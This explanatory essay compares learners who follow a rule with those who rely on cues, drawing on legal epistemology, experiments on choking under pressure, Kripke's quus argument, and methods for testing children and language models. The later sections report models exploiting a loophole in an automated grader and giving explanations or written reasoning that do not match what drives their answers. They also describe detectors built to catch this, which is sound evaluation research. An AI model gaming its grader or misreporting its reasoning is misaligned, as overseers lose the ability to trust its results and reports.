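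*Safety* (McBride, 2017) discusses a legal version of the argument by Michael Pardo, who holds that trials aim at knowledge or something close to it. Pardo's example adapts the case of the fake barns. A video shows the only taxi in town hitting a pedestrian, and the jury finds against the taxi's owner. The jury doesn't know that the town contains hundreds of other cars that look just like the taxi. The taxi caused the images on the video, so the evidence is causally connected to the verdict. Pardo thinks the verdict is still defective, because the jury could easily have blamed the owner for an accident that one of the other cars caused.

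McBride replies with a case in which a jury seems to have knowledge without safety. An honest witness gives true evidence against a guilty gangster. A rival gang had planned to replace the defendant with an innocent double if the defendant's brother got onto the jury. The brother passed 99 of the 100 tests for jury service and failed the last one by chance, so the gang never made the switch. The jury could easily have convicted the wrong man on the same witness's word, but it seems to know that the man in front of it is guilty. McBride suggests that this case differs from the lookalike cars partly because the cars are really there, whereas the switch never happened. Our judgement about such a contrived example may be weak evidence, but the example shows that a defender of safety has to say which near misses count.

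### Knowledge or probability

We could also say that the court does not know that Blue Bus caused the crash, and should not act without knowing. Vandenburgh uses this view, which John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley defended in 2008, to explain when machine-learning models deserve trust. To use a model's output without further inquiry, we have to be in a position to know that it is right. Vandenburgh compares a model that does not meet this standard to someone who tells us things they know 90 percent of the time and makes things up the other 10 percent. We would not simply believe such a person, despite their good record.

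But people sensibly take an umbrella when the chance of rain is only 40 percent, without knowing whether it will rain. A defender of the knowledge view can answer that these people know the chance of rain and act on that. The court also knows the chance in its case, which is 80 percent, so the defender has to explain why knowing the chance justifies carrying an umbrella but not making a company pay.

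Someone who thinks that only probability should count will tell the court to find Blue Bus liable. If the court does so in all 100 crashes, it makes 20 mistakes, and if it always refuses, it makes 80. When the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, refusing is much worse. According to Vandenburgh, some writers on machine learning similarly regard a model's reliance on odd features as a problem only if it makes the model less reliable in practice.

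Defenders of probability can also explain part of the hesitation. Blue Bus may run few buses on that street, or the claimant may have failed to produce a witness because the witness saw a red bus. In either case, the real probability is below 80 percent. This is a good reason for caution in actual trials, but it does not explain why people hesitate even when they accept the 80 percent figure.

Incentives may explain more. If Blue Bus pays for all 100 crashes, its rivals pay for none and have less reason to drive carefully. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher think this is why sensitive evidence should matter in law, and they doubt that knowledge should matter for its own sake. Another solution is for Blue Bus to pay 80 percent of the damages in every case. California's Supreme Court allowed something like this in 1980, when women harmed by the drug DES could not tell which manufacturer had made the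 pills their mothers took. Over 100 equally serious crashes, Blue Bus would pay the right total, although it would pay too little for the 80 it caused and too much for the other 20.

The probability view seems right for someone deciding whether to rely on a learner's answer in a single case from a known mix. If the stakes are modest and the mix is stable, a cue with a good record is worth using. The other accounts matter because people seldom know the mix that well. For example, a court that relies on the company's share of the buses has a good record only as long as that share stays high.

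### Do the stakes change what a person knows?

In a case central to Jason Stanley's 2005 book, Hannah is driving home on a Friday and plans to deposit her pay at the bank. The queue is long, and she remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she considers coming back tomorrow. In one version, nothing important depends on when she deposits the money. In the other, she has a large bill coming and almost nothing in her account, so it would be a disaster if the bank were closed tomorrow.

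Suppose Hannah's evidence makes it 97 percent likely that the bank will be open. If a wasted trip is only twice as bad as the queue, the threshold is about 67 percent, so she should come back tomorrow. If missing the bill is 100 times as bad as the queue, the threshold rises to 99 percent, so she should join the queue. Nearly everyone agrees about what she should do in each version, but there is dispute over whether she *knows* that the bank will be open.

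Stanley argues that a person may know something when little is at stake and not know it when a lot is, even with the same evidence. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath had defended a similar view in 2002. In their example, a stranger at a Boston station says that a train makes all the small stops. The stranger's word is good enough for a passenger who is idly curious, but not for one whose career depends on getting off at one of those stops. Fantl and McGrath argue that if someone knows something is true, it is reasonable for them to act as if it is. Since it is not reasonable for the second passenger to board without checking, they conclude that this passenger does not know that the train makes all the small stops.

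In Dutant's argument about the value of knowledge, whatever a person knows has a probability of 1, which is above every threshold. By that reasoning, if Hannah knows that the bank will be open, she should drive home however large the bill is. Avoiding this result requires saying either that she no longer knows this when the bill is large enough, or that people may know something and still need to allow for being wrong about it.

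Critics prefer the second answer. It would be odd if Hannah could come to know the bank's opening hours by learning that a friend has paid her bill, since the payment has nothing to do with when the bank opens. In Jessica Brown's example, a surgeon checks a patient's records just before removing a kidney. A student asks whether the surgeon already knows which kidney is diseased, and a nurse replies that of course she does, but removing the wrong one would be terrible. On this view, sensible people check even things they know when a mistake would be serious. A third group of philosophers, the contextualists, think that the word "know" sets a higher standard when the speakers have more to lose.

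The nurse's reply sounds natural to many people, which is evidence against the view held by Stanley and by Fantl and McGrath. Still, "I know the bank will be open, but I can't risk it" sounds slightly strange, and their view explains why. Which view is right makes little difference to whether anyone should rely on a pattern, and under all of them Hannah should join the queue.

### Learning for a bonus

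People may also make more mistakes when more depends on the answer, though the probability of being right has stayed the same in the discussion so far. Psychologists call it choking under pressure when people do worse than their skill would lead us to expect, and they have two main explanations. According to *distraction* theories, worries take up working memory needed for the task. According to *explicit monitoring* theories, pressure makes people attend too closely to something they do better without thinking. In one study, pressure made expert baseball players better at judging which way their bat was moving but worse at hitting the ball.

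Markman, Maddox and Worthy (2006), in *Choking and Excelling Under Pressure*, tested the distraction theory with the two kinds of category task. People sorted striped patches that varied in the width and angle of their stripes. Width alone decided the category in the rule-based task, while both width and angle mattered in the information-integration task. Some people were asked only to do their best, while others believed that a cash bonus for themselves and a partner, who did not actually exist, depended on how well they did.

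The bonus hurt learning in the rule-based task, as the distraction theory predicts, because trying out rules takes working memory. But people under pressure did better in the information-integration task. The researchers had also expected this, because trying out explicit rules interferes with that task.

The improvement has not been easy to reproduce. In *What is pressure?* (2009), the same researchers found both effects again in a version where people earned points for right answers. But when McCoy, Hutchinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 116 students in *Is Pressure Stressful?* (2013), the bonus hurt rule-based learning and had no reliable effect on information integration. To earn the bonus, students had to get 80 percent right in the last block of 80 patches, and they heard that their partner had already done so.

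McCoy and colleagues also worked out which strategy best fitted each student's answers. In the last block of the rule-based task, 9 percent of the students without a bonus seemed to be guessing, compared with 25 percent of those with one. This difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that pressure might lower scores by making more students guess. Students who used a rule got about 82 percent right, and those who guessed got about 56 percent.

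The bonus did not make students feel distressed or raise their heart rates, so pressure can impair learning without causing much stress. But across this experiment and a second one, students who said they found the rule-based task more distressing were less accurate on it, with a correlation of −0.47. The distress may have caused their errors or resulted from them.

### Being watched

A bonus makes people think about the result, while an audience may make them think about what they are doing. In *Choking Under Pressure*, DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) suspected that each kind of pressure harms a different kind of learning. They used the same kind of coloured cards as Crossley and colleagues. One feature decided the category in the rule-based task, and three features decided it in the other task.

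The researchers first tested distractions instead of pressure. Students learned one rule-based category and one information-integration category, then two more while doing a second task. Some had to watch for the letter S between cards, which slowed rule-based learning but had no reliable effect on information integration. Others had to think about how they would sort each card and rate their confidence, which slowed information integration but had no reliable effect on rule-based learning.

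In the main experiment, 130 students learned two categories without added pressure, then two more under one of three conditions. One group continued as before. Another could earn $10 each for themselves and an imaginary partner by improving their score by 20 percent. For the third, the experimenter stood behind a video camera and said that students and professors would watch the film. The table shows the change in the logarithm of the number of cards each group needed, so a positive number means slower learning the second time.

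| | No pressure | Bonus | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based task | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Information-integration task | 0.03 | −0.11 | 0.19 |

Only the 0.16 and the 0.19 differ reliably from zero. The bonus slowed rule-based learning, and the camera slowed information integration. Students rated the two kinds of pressure as about equally strong, so intensity does not seem to explain the difference. The negative figure for the bonus is in the same direction as Markman and colleagues found, but may be due to chance.

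McCoy and colleagues then combined the two kinds of pressure. Students introduced themselves to the supposed partner over an intercom, and the experimenter reminded them that they would discuss their performance with the partner afterwards. This time both kinds of learning suffered. In the last block of the information-integration task, 40 percent of the students under pressure seemed to be guessing, compared with 5 percent of those under no pressure.

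DeCaro and colleagues found that people on camera relied more on explicit rules involving two or three features, and that those who did so took longer to learn. Explicit rules for this task, from the simplest to the more complex, are right for only 75 to 87.5 percent of the cards, so they are not rules in the strict sense, though they are easy to state. Being watched may therefore lead people to use a worse method that they can explain instead of sorting by feel, which can be right for every card.

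Students counted as having learned a category once they got eight cards in a row right, but some may have done this without learning the full category. A student who sorted by a single feature and was right 75 percent of the time would get eight in a row after about 36 cards on average, and students had up to 200. The researchers knew this could happen, so they analysed strategies as well as speed.

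The researchers also tried to undo the harm. When 15 students under pressure from a bonus rated their confidence before each card, their slowdown in rule-based learning was 0.10 and no longer reliable. With so few students, that is weak evidence that the rating helped. The result for the 22 students on camera is more convincing. Watching for the letter S kept them from thinking too much about the cards and brought their slowdown to almost exactly zero.

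Some experiments don't fit this division. In *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning*, people sorted sounds instead of cards, and an extra memory task hurt both kinds of learning. Most people used explicit rules in both sorting tasks, which may explain the result. Researchers often give the same labels to tasks that participants approach differently.

### After long practice

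People seldom face high stakes in the first hour of learning something. In *Choking and Excelling Under Pressure in Experienced Classifiers*, Worthy, Markman and Maddox (2009) trained people for several days on one of the two category tasks, and on the fifth day offered half of them a bonus for themselves and a partner. This time, pressure reportedly hurt people trained on either task, so the advantage of sorting by feel may not last.

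Practice may make the two tasks more alike. In *Automaticity in rule-based and information-integration categorization* (Hélie, Waldschmidt and Ashby, 2010), people sorted more than 10,000 items each. After the first few sessions, there was no longer a measurable difference in behavior between people who had learned a rule and people who had learned to combine features. Swapping the answer keys, which normally does much more harm in the information-integration task, now disrupted both to a similar degree. Someone who has used a rule thousands of times may no longer work through it, and thinking too hard about it could then disrupt their performance, as it can for a golfer making a putt.

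DeCaro and colleagues tested a practised movement by having 60 students press four keys as squares appeared on a screen. The students weren't told that the squares often followed a repeating sequence of 12. After more than 1,500 presses, those under no pressure responded about 10 percent faster to the sequence than to random squares. Pressure from a bonus didn't change this advantage, but pressure from a camera cut it to about 5 percent.

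How people learn a skill also seems to matter. The Psychonomic Society's *Choking under pressure* describes a 2018 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people who picked up a movement skill incidentally, with less awareness of what they were learning, were less likely to choke. *Performance under pressure in skill tasks*, an analysis of professional darts, found no evidence that high pressure affects players on average. Professionals may have learned to cope with pressure, or they may have become professionals because they could already cope with it.

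### When people give up the rule

The category experiments compare two ways of learning that can both lead to perfect answers. Beilock and DeCaro (2007), in *From Poor Performance to Success Under Stress*, come closer to comparing a rule with a cue. They gave 92 students statements such as 34 ≡ 18 (mod 4), which is true because 34 − 18 is 16, which divides exactly by 4. Students worked out in their heads whether each statement was true, and after a third of the problems they wrote down how they had done it.

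The rule of subtracting and then dividing always works, but many students used shortcuts instead. Some reasoned that if all the numbers are even, the division will probably come out exactly. That gives the right answer for 34 ≡ 18 (mod 4) but the wrong one for 52 ≡ 16 (mod 8), because the difference, 36, is not divisible by 8. Beilock and DeCaro calculated how often several shortcuts would succeed on their problems. Half the statements were true, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. One combination of odd-and-even shortcuts was right 66 percent of the time and another 80 percent. Another shortcut, calling a statement false unless the last number was a factor of both the others, was right 58 percent of the time.

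When students were under no pressure, those with more working memory used the rule more and got more problems right. Working memory made no difference to either for students who were offered a bonus and worked in front of a camera. Under pressure, those with the most working memory apparently fell back on the same shortcuts as everyone else. In the formula for mixed learners, pressure raised *w*, the share of problems they answered from a cue.

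Using a shortcut under pressure may have been sensible, since students who used the rule more did worse than those who used it less. Suppose a student calculates correctly 95 percent of the time when relaxed but only 75 percent when worried. A shortcut that works 80 percent of the time is then the better choice for the worried student, though staying calm and calculating would work better still. Students described their strategies in writing afterwards, and the evidence is correlational, so those who stuck with the rule may have differed in other ways.

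People can take an easier route without following a cue. In a second experiment, students had to measure out water using three jugs. With jugs of 23, 96 and 3 units and a target of 67, the only solution is to fill the second jug, then pour off enough to fill the first once and the third twice (96 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 67). After three such problems, students got three that also had a simple solution. For jugs of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the long method works, but so does 23 − 3. Without pressure, students with more working memory were less likely than the others to notice the simple solution. Under pressure, they found it about as often. Because the shortcut was correct, pressure helped them avoid unnecessary work. The result applies only to people who could find the long solution, since Beilock and DeCaro left out 70 students who had not solved all of the first three problems.

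When much depends on the answer, a rule is therefore safer only for someone who can still carry it out. Practice helps, because pressure mainly affects problems that require people to hold several steps in mind. DeCaro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students did just as well under pressure on problems they had practised until they knew the answers by heart.

A person using a rule can also correct mistakes by repeating the problem, which doesn't help a person using a cue. The worried student calculates correctly 75 percent of the time. If the slips are independent, a majority of three attempts will be right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 90 percent. The shortcut gives the same answer on every attempt, so its accuracy stays at 80 percent, which is higher than the rule's with one attempt but lower with three.

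Neither is good enough if a mistake loses 100 times what a right answer gains. The student's attempts also may not be independent, since the same worry affects all of them. Writing the steps down would help more, but the experiment did not allow it. The student would no longer have to remember that 52 − 16 is 36 while dividing by 8, and someone else could check the subtraction.

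## How to tell which one a learner has

More than one procedure fits a learner's answers, no matter how many problems the learner has answered. The philosopher Saul Kripke made this point about addition in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and you answer 125 when someone asks you for 68 + 57. A sceptic objects that the answer is 5, because by "plus" you have always meant *quus*. Quus gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. All the numbers you have added before were below 57, so your past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition.

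### What the sceptic wants

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition and not quus. The sceptic does not doubt your memory or your arithmetic. You might reply that you were following an instruction, such as counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can give "count" a strange meaning too. You might reply that addition is the simpler hypothesis, which would help us choose between two claims about what you meant, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for either claim to describe. If there is no such fact, nobody ever means one thing rather than another by any word, a conclusion Kripke calls "insane and intolerable".

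One popular reply is that you meant addition because you were disposed to give sums. But some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before dying, so your dispositions also fit a version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass can be disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it will never get there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would be the same glass there, whereas a person would need an impossibly large brain to add those numbers. With a brain like that, the person could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't credit them with that ability now.

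Mistakes are a bigger problem for this reply. Smith never carries, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. If what she means by "+" depends only on how she is disposed to answer, then 28 is the right answer to the question as she understands it. Kripke's underlying objection is that meaning determines what someone should say, not just what they are disposed to say.

Other philosophers hold that meaning addition is a basic kind of fact, which we should not expect to explain in other terms. The solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein is to stop searching for a fact about the individual and examine when people say that someone means something. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, we judge that a woman means green by "green" if her use of the word agrees with ours. Critics reply that this requires a fact about whether we are following our own standard of agreement,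 which is the kind of fact the sceptic denies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke endorses neither the sceptic's argument nor this solution.

### Why a teacher needs less

A teacher doesn't need to settle this dispute. The right answer to 19 + 19 is 38 whatever Smith means by the plus sign, and the teacher only wants to predict what Smith will write next time. Few predictions are plausible, because children's errors have causes, such as a missing step, and we know of nothing that would make a child borrow perfectly up to 57 and then always answer 5.

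Once the list of rivals is short, a single problem can give strong evidence about which one a learner has. The six children in the opening table give the same answer to 58 − 32 but six different responses to 52 − 38. Suppose one pupil in ten has the bug of always taking the smaller digit from the larger, about the rate VanLehn found, and the rest borrow. Pupils with the bug write 26 for 52 − 38 about 95 percent of the time. Pupils who borrow slip 5 percent of the time, and one slip in ten gives 26, so they write it 0.5 percent of the time. The answer 26 is therefore 190 times as likely from a pupil with the bug, and it raises the odds that this pupil has the bug from 1:9 to about 21:1. Even a hundred correct answers to problems without borrowing would not change the odds.

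A neural network's correct answers deserve more suspicion than a child's. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models. They report that models trained on addition were nearly always right for numbers up to the length they had trained on, but that accuracy collapsed on longer ones, which is close to quus. They conclude that success on a finite set of new problems does not establish that a model has the rule. They are right, but this is true of every possible test, including theirs, so it is more useful to ask which rival patterns a given test can exclude.

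| Test | What it can rule out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New problems from the same source | Memorised answers | The cue is still there |
| Problems with essential information removed | That success on these problems requires the rule | The learner may not use the cue when the problem is complete |
| Pairs that differ in one respect | Reliance on the cue that changed | Other cues remain, or the change alters how people read the problem |
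| An explanation | A wrong procedure that the learner can describe | Fluent learners can be wrong, and skilled ones can be tongue-tied |
| Confidence partway through the working | An answer fixed before the working began | Someone who knows the answer by heart is also sure early |
| Inspection of the mechanism | Rival procedures, if researchers can read the whole mechanism | Researchers usually can't, and another part may control the answer |

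### New problems from the same source

Developers usually test a model on examples held back from training. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the score is a fair estimate of future accuracy if the test problems are a random sample from the same source as future problems. A score of 95 percent on 1,000 problems has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. But the estimate is fair only if nobody used the test problems to choose the model. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten true-or-false questions, about one of them will get full marks, and that score doesn't predict how the same person will do next time.

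A good score on new problems shows that a learner has not just memorised the practice answers, but the learner may still be relying on a cue that also appears in the new problems, as the Covid X-ray networks did.

In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky separate two generalisations that people tend to confuse. A model generalises from its training examples to the test set, and then people generalise from the test set to wherever they want to use the model. The test score measures only the first. People cannot justify the second by pointing out that new settings have usually resembled old ones, because that assumes what they need to prove. Spelda and Stritecky settle for giving more weight to whichever methods have done best so far. In the long run, this does about as well as the best available method, which may still be bad.

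### Removing the words a reader needs

Another way to look for a cue is to delete information that the rule requires and see whether the learner still succeeds. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, did this with a standard language task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the MNLI collection, writers often used words such as "not" and "never" in the second sentence when it contradicted the first. A simple program that sees only the second sentence gets 54.3 percent right, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. A later collection, ANLI, has fewer such cues because people wrote its sentences to fool strong models.

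The researchers deleted every noun and calculated what share of each model's above-chance score remained. With chance at 33.3 percent, a model that falls from 90 to 70 percent keeps (70 − 33.3)/(90 − 33.3), or about 65 percent. Systems that answered directly kept 36 to 72 percent on MNLI but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception, keeping 43 percent on MNLI and 38 percent on ANLI.

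Memorisation does not seem to explain this difference, even though MNLI has been online for years. The models lost about as much on items whose first sentence appeared in a public collection of training text as they did on the rest. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also built 368 new items from recent Wikipedia text, which no model could have seen. All eight language models kept more of their score on new items in MNLI's style (50 to 75 percent) than on new items without the best-known cues (37 to 57 percent). But when the researchers deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", the models kept more of their score on the items without those cues.

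Much of MNLI can therefore be solved without the words a human reader needs, but the models may not solve it that way when the words are there. With nothing deleted, all eight models got 93 to 98 percent of the new cue-free items right, so they could draw the inference without the usual cues. A high MNLI score doesn't show whether a model understands the sentences, because a model could get much of that score from cues, and one that understood every sentence would score just as well.

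The new items were easy, and only one volunteer checked the label on most of them, so the agreement among all eight models is more informative than the exact percentages. A model can also keep scoring well after text is deleted even if the remaining wording gives no cue to the answer. On a set of yes-or-no medical questions, models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance performance with all the evidence removed, most likely because they had already learned the answers.

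### Pairs that differ in one respect

Deleting part of a problem leaves it damaged, whereas both problems in a well-made pair are ordinary ones. Changing 58 − 32 to 52 − 38, or taking the trick out of a riddle, alters the deep structure but keeps the surface. Turning a sum into a story about eggs changes the surface but keeps the deep structure.

It helps to mark such problems in pairs. Suppose each problem has two possible answers, and the cue gives the right answer to one problem in each pair and the wrong answer to the other.

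| Learner | Each problem marked separately | Mark given only if both are right |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the cue | 50% | 0% |
| Always guesses | 50% | 25% |
| Uses the rule but slips on one problem in ten | 90% | 81% |

Barman and colleagues wrote pairs of math problems that share the same relations between quantities but differ in nearly everything else. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the other, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and then 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. Both answers are (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*. The models had to write a formula for the first problem and then apply it to the second. Two versions of Qwen3 solved 91.6 and 90.2 percent of the second problems directly, a gap of 1.4 points, but only 86.9 and 72.0 percent when they used their formulas, a gap of about 15.

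With much larger numbers, the better model's score on the formula test fell to 43.5 percent. On the 191 problems for which it had written the right formula, its correct answers dropped from 181 to 90. But a model that writes (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d* and then multiplies wrongly has not followed a cue. These failures look more like mistakes in carrying out a rule, so they are poor evidence that the model lacked one.

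A pair can test only for a cue that somebody thought of changing, and even a small change to a question can matter. Studdiford and Lupyan told people that soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, and asked where the soup was. Most correctly chose the table over the stove. When told instead that the soup was on the table and asked what happened to its temperature, people often got it wrong. A tester who asked only one of these questions could conclude that people understand stoves or that they don't, depending on the question. Studdiford and Lupyan also cite earlier work in which people who could say how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. They knew the rule, but the odd digits at the front still affected their answers.

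In *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2025) question the tests psychologists use on people. One is the Winograd schema, a sentence like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. Psychologists assumed that success required a mental model of the situation. Language models now succeed on some of these tests, sometimes for the wrong reason, so a person's success may also be weaker evidence of a mental model than it seemed.

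### Asking for an explanation

If a pupil says "I take the smaller digit from the larger", the teacher has found the faulty rule and can stop testing. Asking for an explanation is less useful when the explanation sounds right or the learner can't give one. Benny could explain why .3 + .4 and 3/10 + 4/10 had different answers, although the two sums are equal, and a skilled carpenter may be unable to say why the chisel goes where it does.

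Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, measured a language model's actions and explanations separately in two tasks. In one, the model chose instructions to make a program run faster, and was given only indirect signs of what the processor was doing. In the other, it adjusted the settings for training a neural network, and was given the network's errors directly. An action succeeded if it improved the result, and an explanation counted as right if the measurements changed as it predicted.

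| Task | Actions that succeeded | Explanations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning a network's training | 60% | 90% |

If both rates cover the same steps, at least 31 percent of the steps in the first task combined a successful action with a wrong explanation. In one case, the model predicted fewer cache misses (delays while the processor fetches data from slower memory), and the program became about 1 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses barely changed. In the second task, at least 30 percent of the steps combined a right explanation with a failed action. For example, the model correctly identified that a change of method had made training unstable, but its remedy raised the error from 0.77 to 1.17. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have detected either problem from their quality.

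Chacón Sartori argues that understanding requires a *basing relation*, meaning that the learner acts because of the explanation it gives. The carpenter acts from experience without an explanation, while the model gives explanations that may have nothing to do with its actions. The first task supports the argument better than the second, since doctors often understand illnesses they can diagnose but not cure. Even in the first task, some correct explanations may have counted as wrong because the available measurements could not detect the cause. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty at 10 to 15 points. The two tasks also differ in much more than what the model could observe.

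We can also compare an explanation with the learner's other choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each with four features rated low, medium or high. They used one set of choices to estimate each feature's weight. A feature's influence on a choice is its weight times the difference between the two options' ratings on that feature. If safety has a weight of 1 and efficacy has a weight of 0.8, and the chosen drug is one level better on safety and two levels better on efficacy, then efficacy had more influence on the choice (1.6, compared with 1 for safety).

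These weights predicted 80.4 percent of new choices, but the feature a model named as most important matched the one calculated from the weights only 61 percent of the time. The models picked an irrelevant feature, such as symmetrical packaging, in well under 1 percent of cases, so they were not naming features at random. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the weights, which predicted about a fifth of the new choices incorrectly.

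Written working has similar problems. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a column-by-column method for addition and told it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but all the steps were right in only 24 of those. It may have solved the other 66 by a different sound method that it didn't write down. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a study of several open models in which 30 to 60 percent of the written steps had little effect on the answer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this kind of criticism and says the company's model reasons as a human would. Several researchers in the article accept that results from small open models may not apply to the newest models, whose developers do not publish the raw working.

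### Confidence that rises too early

A learner who works an answer out should become surer of it along the way, while one who takes it from a hint can be sure from the start. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a detector on this idea in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (September 2026). They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes when a hint or a loophole in the marking is present but fails once they remove it.

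Researchers gave models shortcuts in three ways. They told models that a Stanford professor thought a particular answer was correct, trained models on mathematics problems where the question number was the answer, and trained models with a marking program that accepted any multiple of 5.

To use the detector, the researchers interrupt a model after each step of its working and make it answer immediately. They measure the entropy of its probabilities for the next word, which is low when one option is much more likely than the rest. Entropy is 2 bits when four options are equally likely, but about 0.24 bits when one has a 97 percent chance and the other three have 1 percent each. Low entropy from the early steps onwards suggests that the model is using a shortcut.

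The table shows mathematics results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. Each score combines the share of flagged answers that were shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that were flagged. A perfect detector would score 1.

| Method | Professor's hint | Question number | Faulty marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the working | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Eight trial answers at each step | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
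| Early confidence | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Early confidence did about as well as repeated trial answers, or better, in about a tenth of the time. It was less accurate on code, where it scored between 0.63 and 0.80 for the same model. If half the answers were shortcuts, flagging every answer would score 0.67, so the results for the professor's hint are modest. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might read the working better.

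The definition tests whether a model needs the hint, not whether it used it, so a model that copied the hint for a problem it could have solved anyway would not count as taking a shortcut. The detector could also raise false alarms, because anyone who knows 7 × 8 by heart is certain of the answer before doing any working. Zhang and colleagues used hard mathematics problems, where instant certainty is more suspicious.

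### Inspecting the mechanism

Different methods can give the same answer to every possible problem. There are only 12,769 possible problems for the network that adds numbers on a clock, so researchers could check them all and rule out quus. But a complete table of memorised answers would also pass. Researchers had to look inside the network to tell that it was using trigonometry.

Large models are much harder to interpret. To separate the attention heads that respond to relations from those that respond to content, Studdiford and Lupyan made six variants of each problem, half with a different relation and half with different content. They copied the activity of one head at a time from a variant into the original problem and measured how far the answer moved. The content heads were better than the relation heads at predicting which problems people would find hard. This method identifies parts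 of a model that influence its answer, but it doesn't show what procedure they carry out together. The labels also depend on which variants the researchers chose. For example, a head that distinguishes paintings from mountains might be responding to whether the scene is indoors. The researchers could not examine the highest-scoring models, so they could not tell whether those models had more abstract knowledge or just better patterns.

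## How teaching and training can lead to the rule

A learner has little reason to give up a cue that keeps leading to right answers. A teacher can change this by choosing practice problems on which the cue fails and the rule still works, and developers can choose training data for AI models in the same way. This takes effort, and it makes learners more likely to learn the rule, but they can still end up using a wrong procedure that also gives right answers on the new problems.

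### Adding borrowing to the worksheet

Suppose one in twenty subtraction problems on a worksheet needs borrowing. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger scores 95 percent, beating a classmate who borrows but gets only 90 percent right. If half the problems need borrowing, the pupil scores 50 percent and the classmate still scores 90.

A single subtraction problem that requires borrowing, 52 − 38, is enough to rule out the pupil's procedure. But other wrong procedures give the correct answer, 14, so the teacher needs different problems to catch them.

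| What the pupil does | 58 − 32 | 52 − 38 | 365 − 109 | 304 − 126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrows correctly | 26 | 14 | 256 | 178 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 26 | **26** | **264** | **222** |
| Always borrows from the leftmost digit | 26 | 14 | **166** | **88** |
| Turns a zero into 9 to borrow from it, but takes nothing from the next digit | 26 | 14 | 256 | **278** |
| Borrows for the units even when there is no need | **16** | 14 | 256 | 178 |

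A pupil who always borrows from the leftmost digit gets every two-digit sum right, because the tens digit is both the leftmost digit and the one next to the units. A pupil who borrows for the units every time would get full marks on a worksheet containing only sums like 52 − 38, so the teacher has to include some that need no borrowing. Each of the four wrong procedures gives a wrong answer to at least one of 58 − 32 and 304 − 126.

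To choose such problems, the teacher has to know which mistakes to expect. The pupil also needs an explanation, because marks can show that a procedure fails but not how to borrow. Benny had answers marked wrong for years and blamed the answer key. Brown and VanLehn found that children who get stuck often improvise, so a pupil who is given borrowing problems without an explanation may just replace one bug with another.

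### A general, a fire chief and a tumour

People can also know a solution and fail to notice that it applies. Psychologists have studied this with a problem that Karl Duncker published in 1945. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that their effects add up only where they meet. About one person in ten thinks of this unaided.

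Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, had students memorise three stories before they saw the problem. In one, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off mines on the roads to it, so the general sends small groups down many roads at the same time. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students found the solution with the rays. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 did, and two of those gave partial answers and said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well. In another experiment, students memorised only that story, and 41 percent of those who read it before seeing the problem solved the problem without a hint.

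In later experiments, described in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried to draw attention to the principle behind the general's story. Stating the principle or adding a diagram rarely led people to use the story unprompted. They did so more often after comparing it with a second story, about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw their buckets of water at once. Chi and VanLehn (2012), in *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features*, report that 91 percent of people who described the similarity well then solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with 30 percent of those who described it badly. Part of that gap may exist because people who write good descriptions are also better at solving problems.

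Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, avoided this difficulty by assigning students to groups at random. Two of the groups read and summarised both stories, but only one had to compare them. Before any hint, 47 percent of the students who compared the stories solved the problem, versus 16 percent of the other group.

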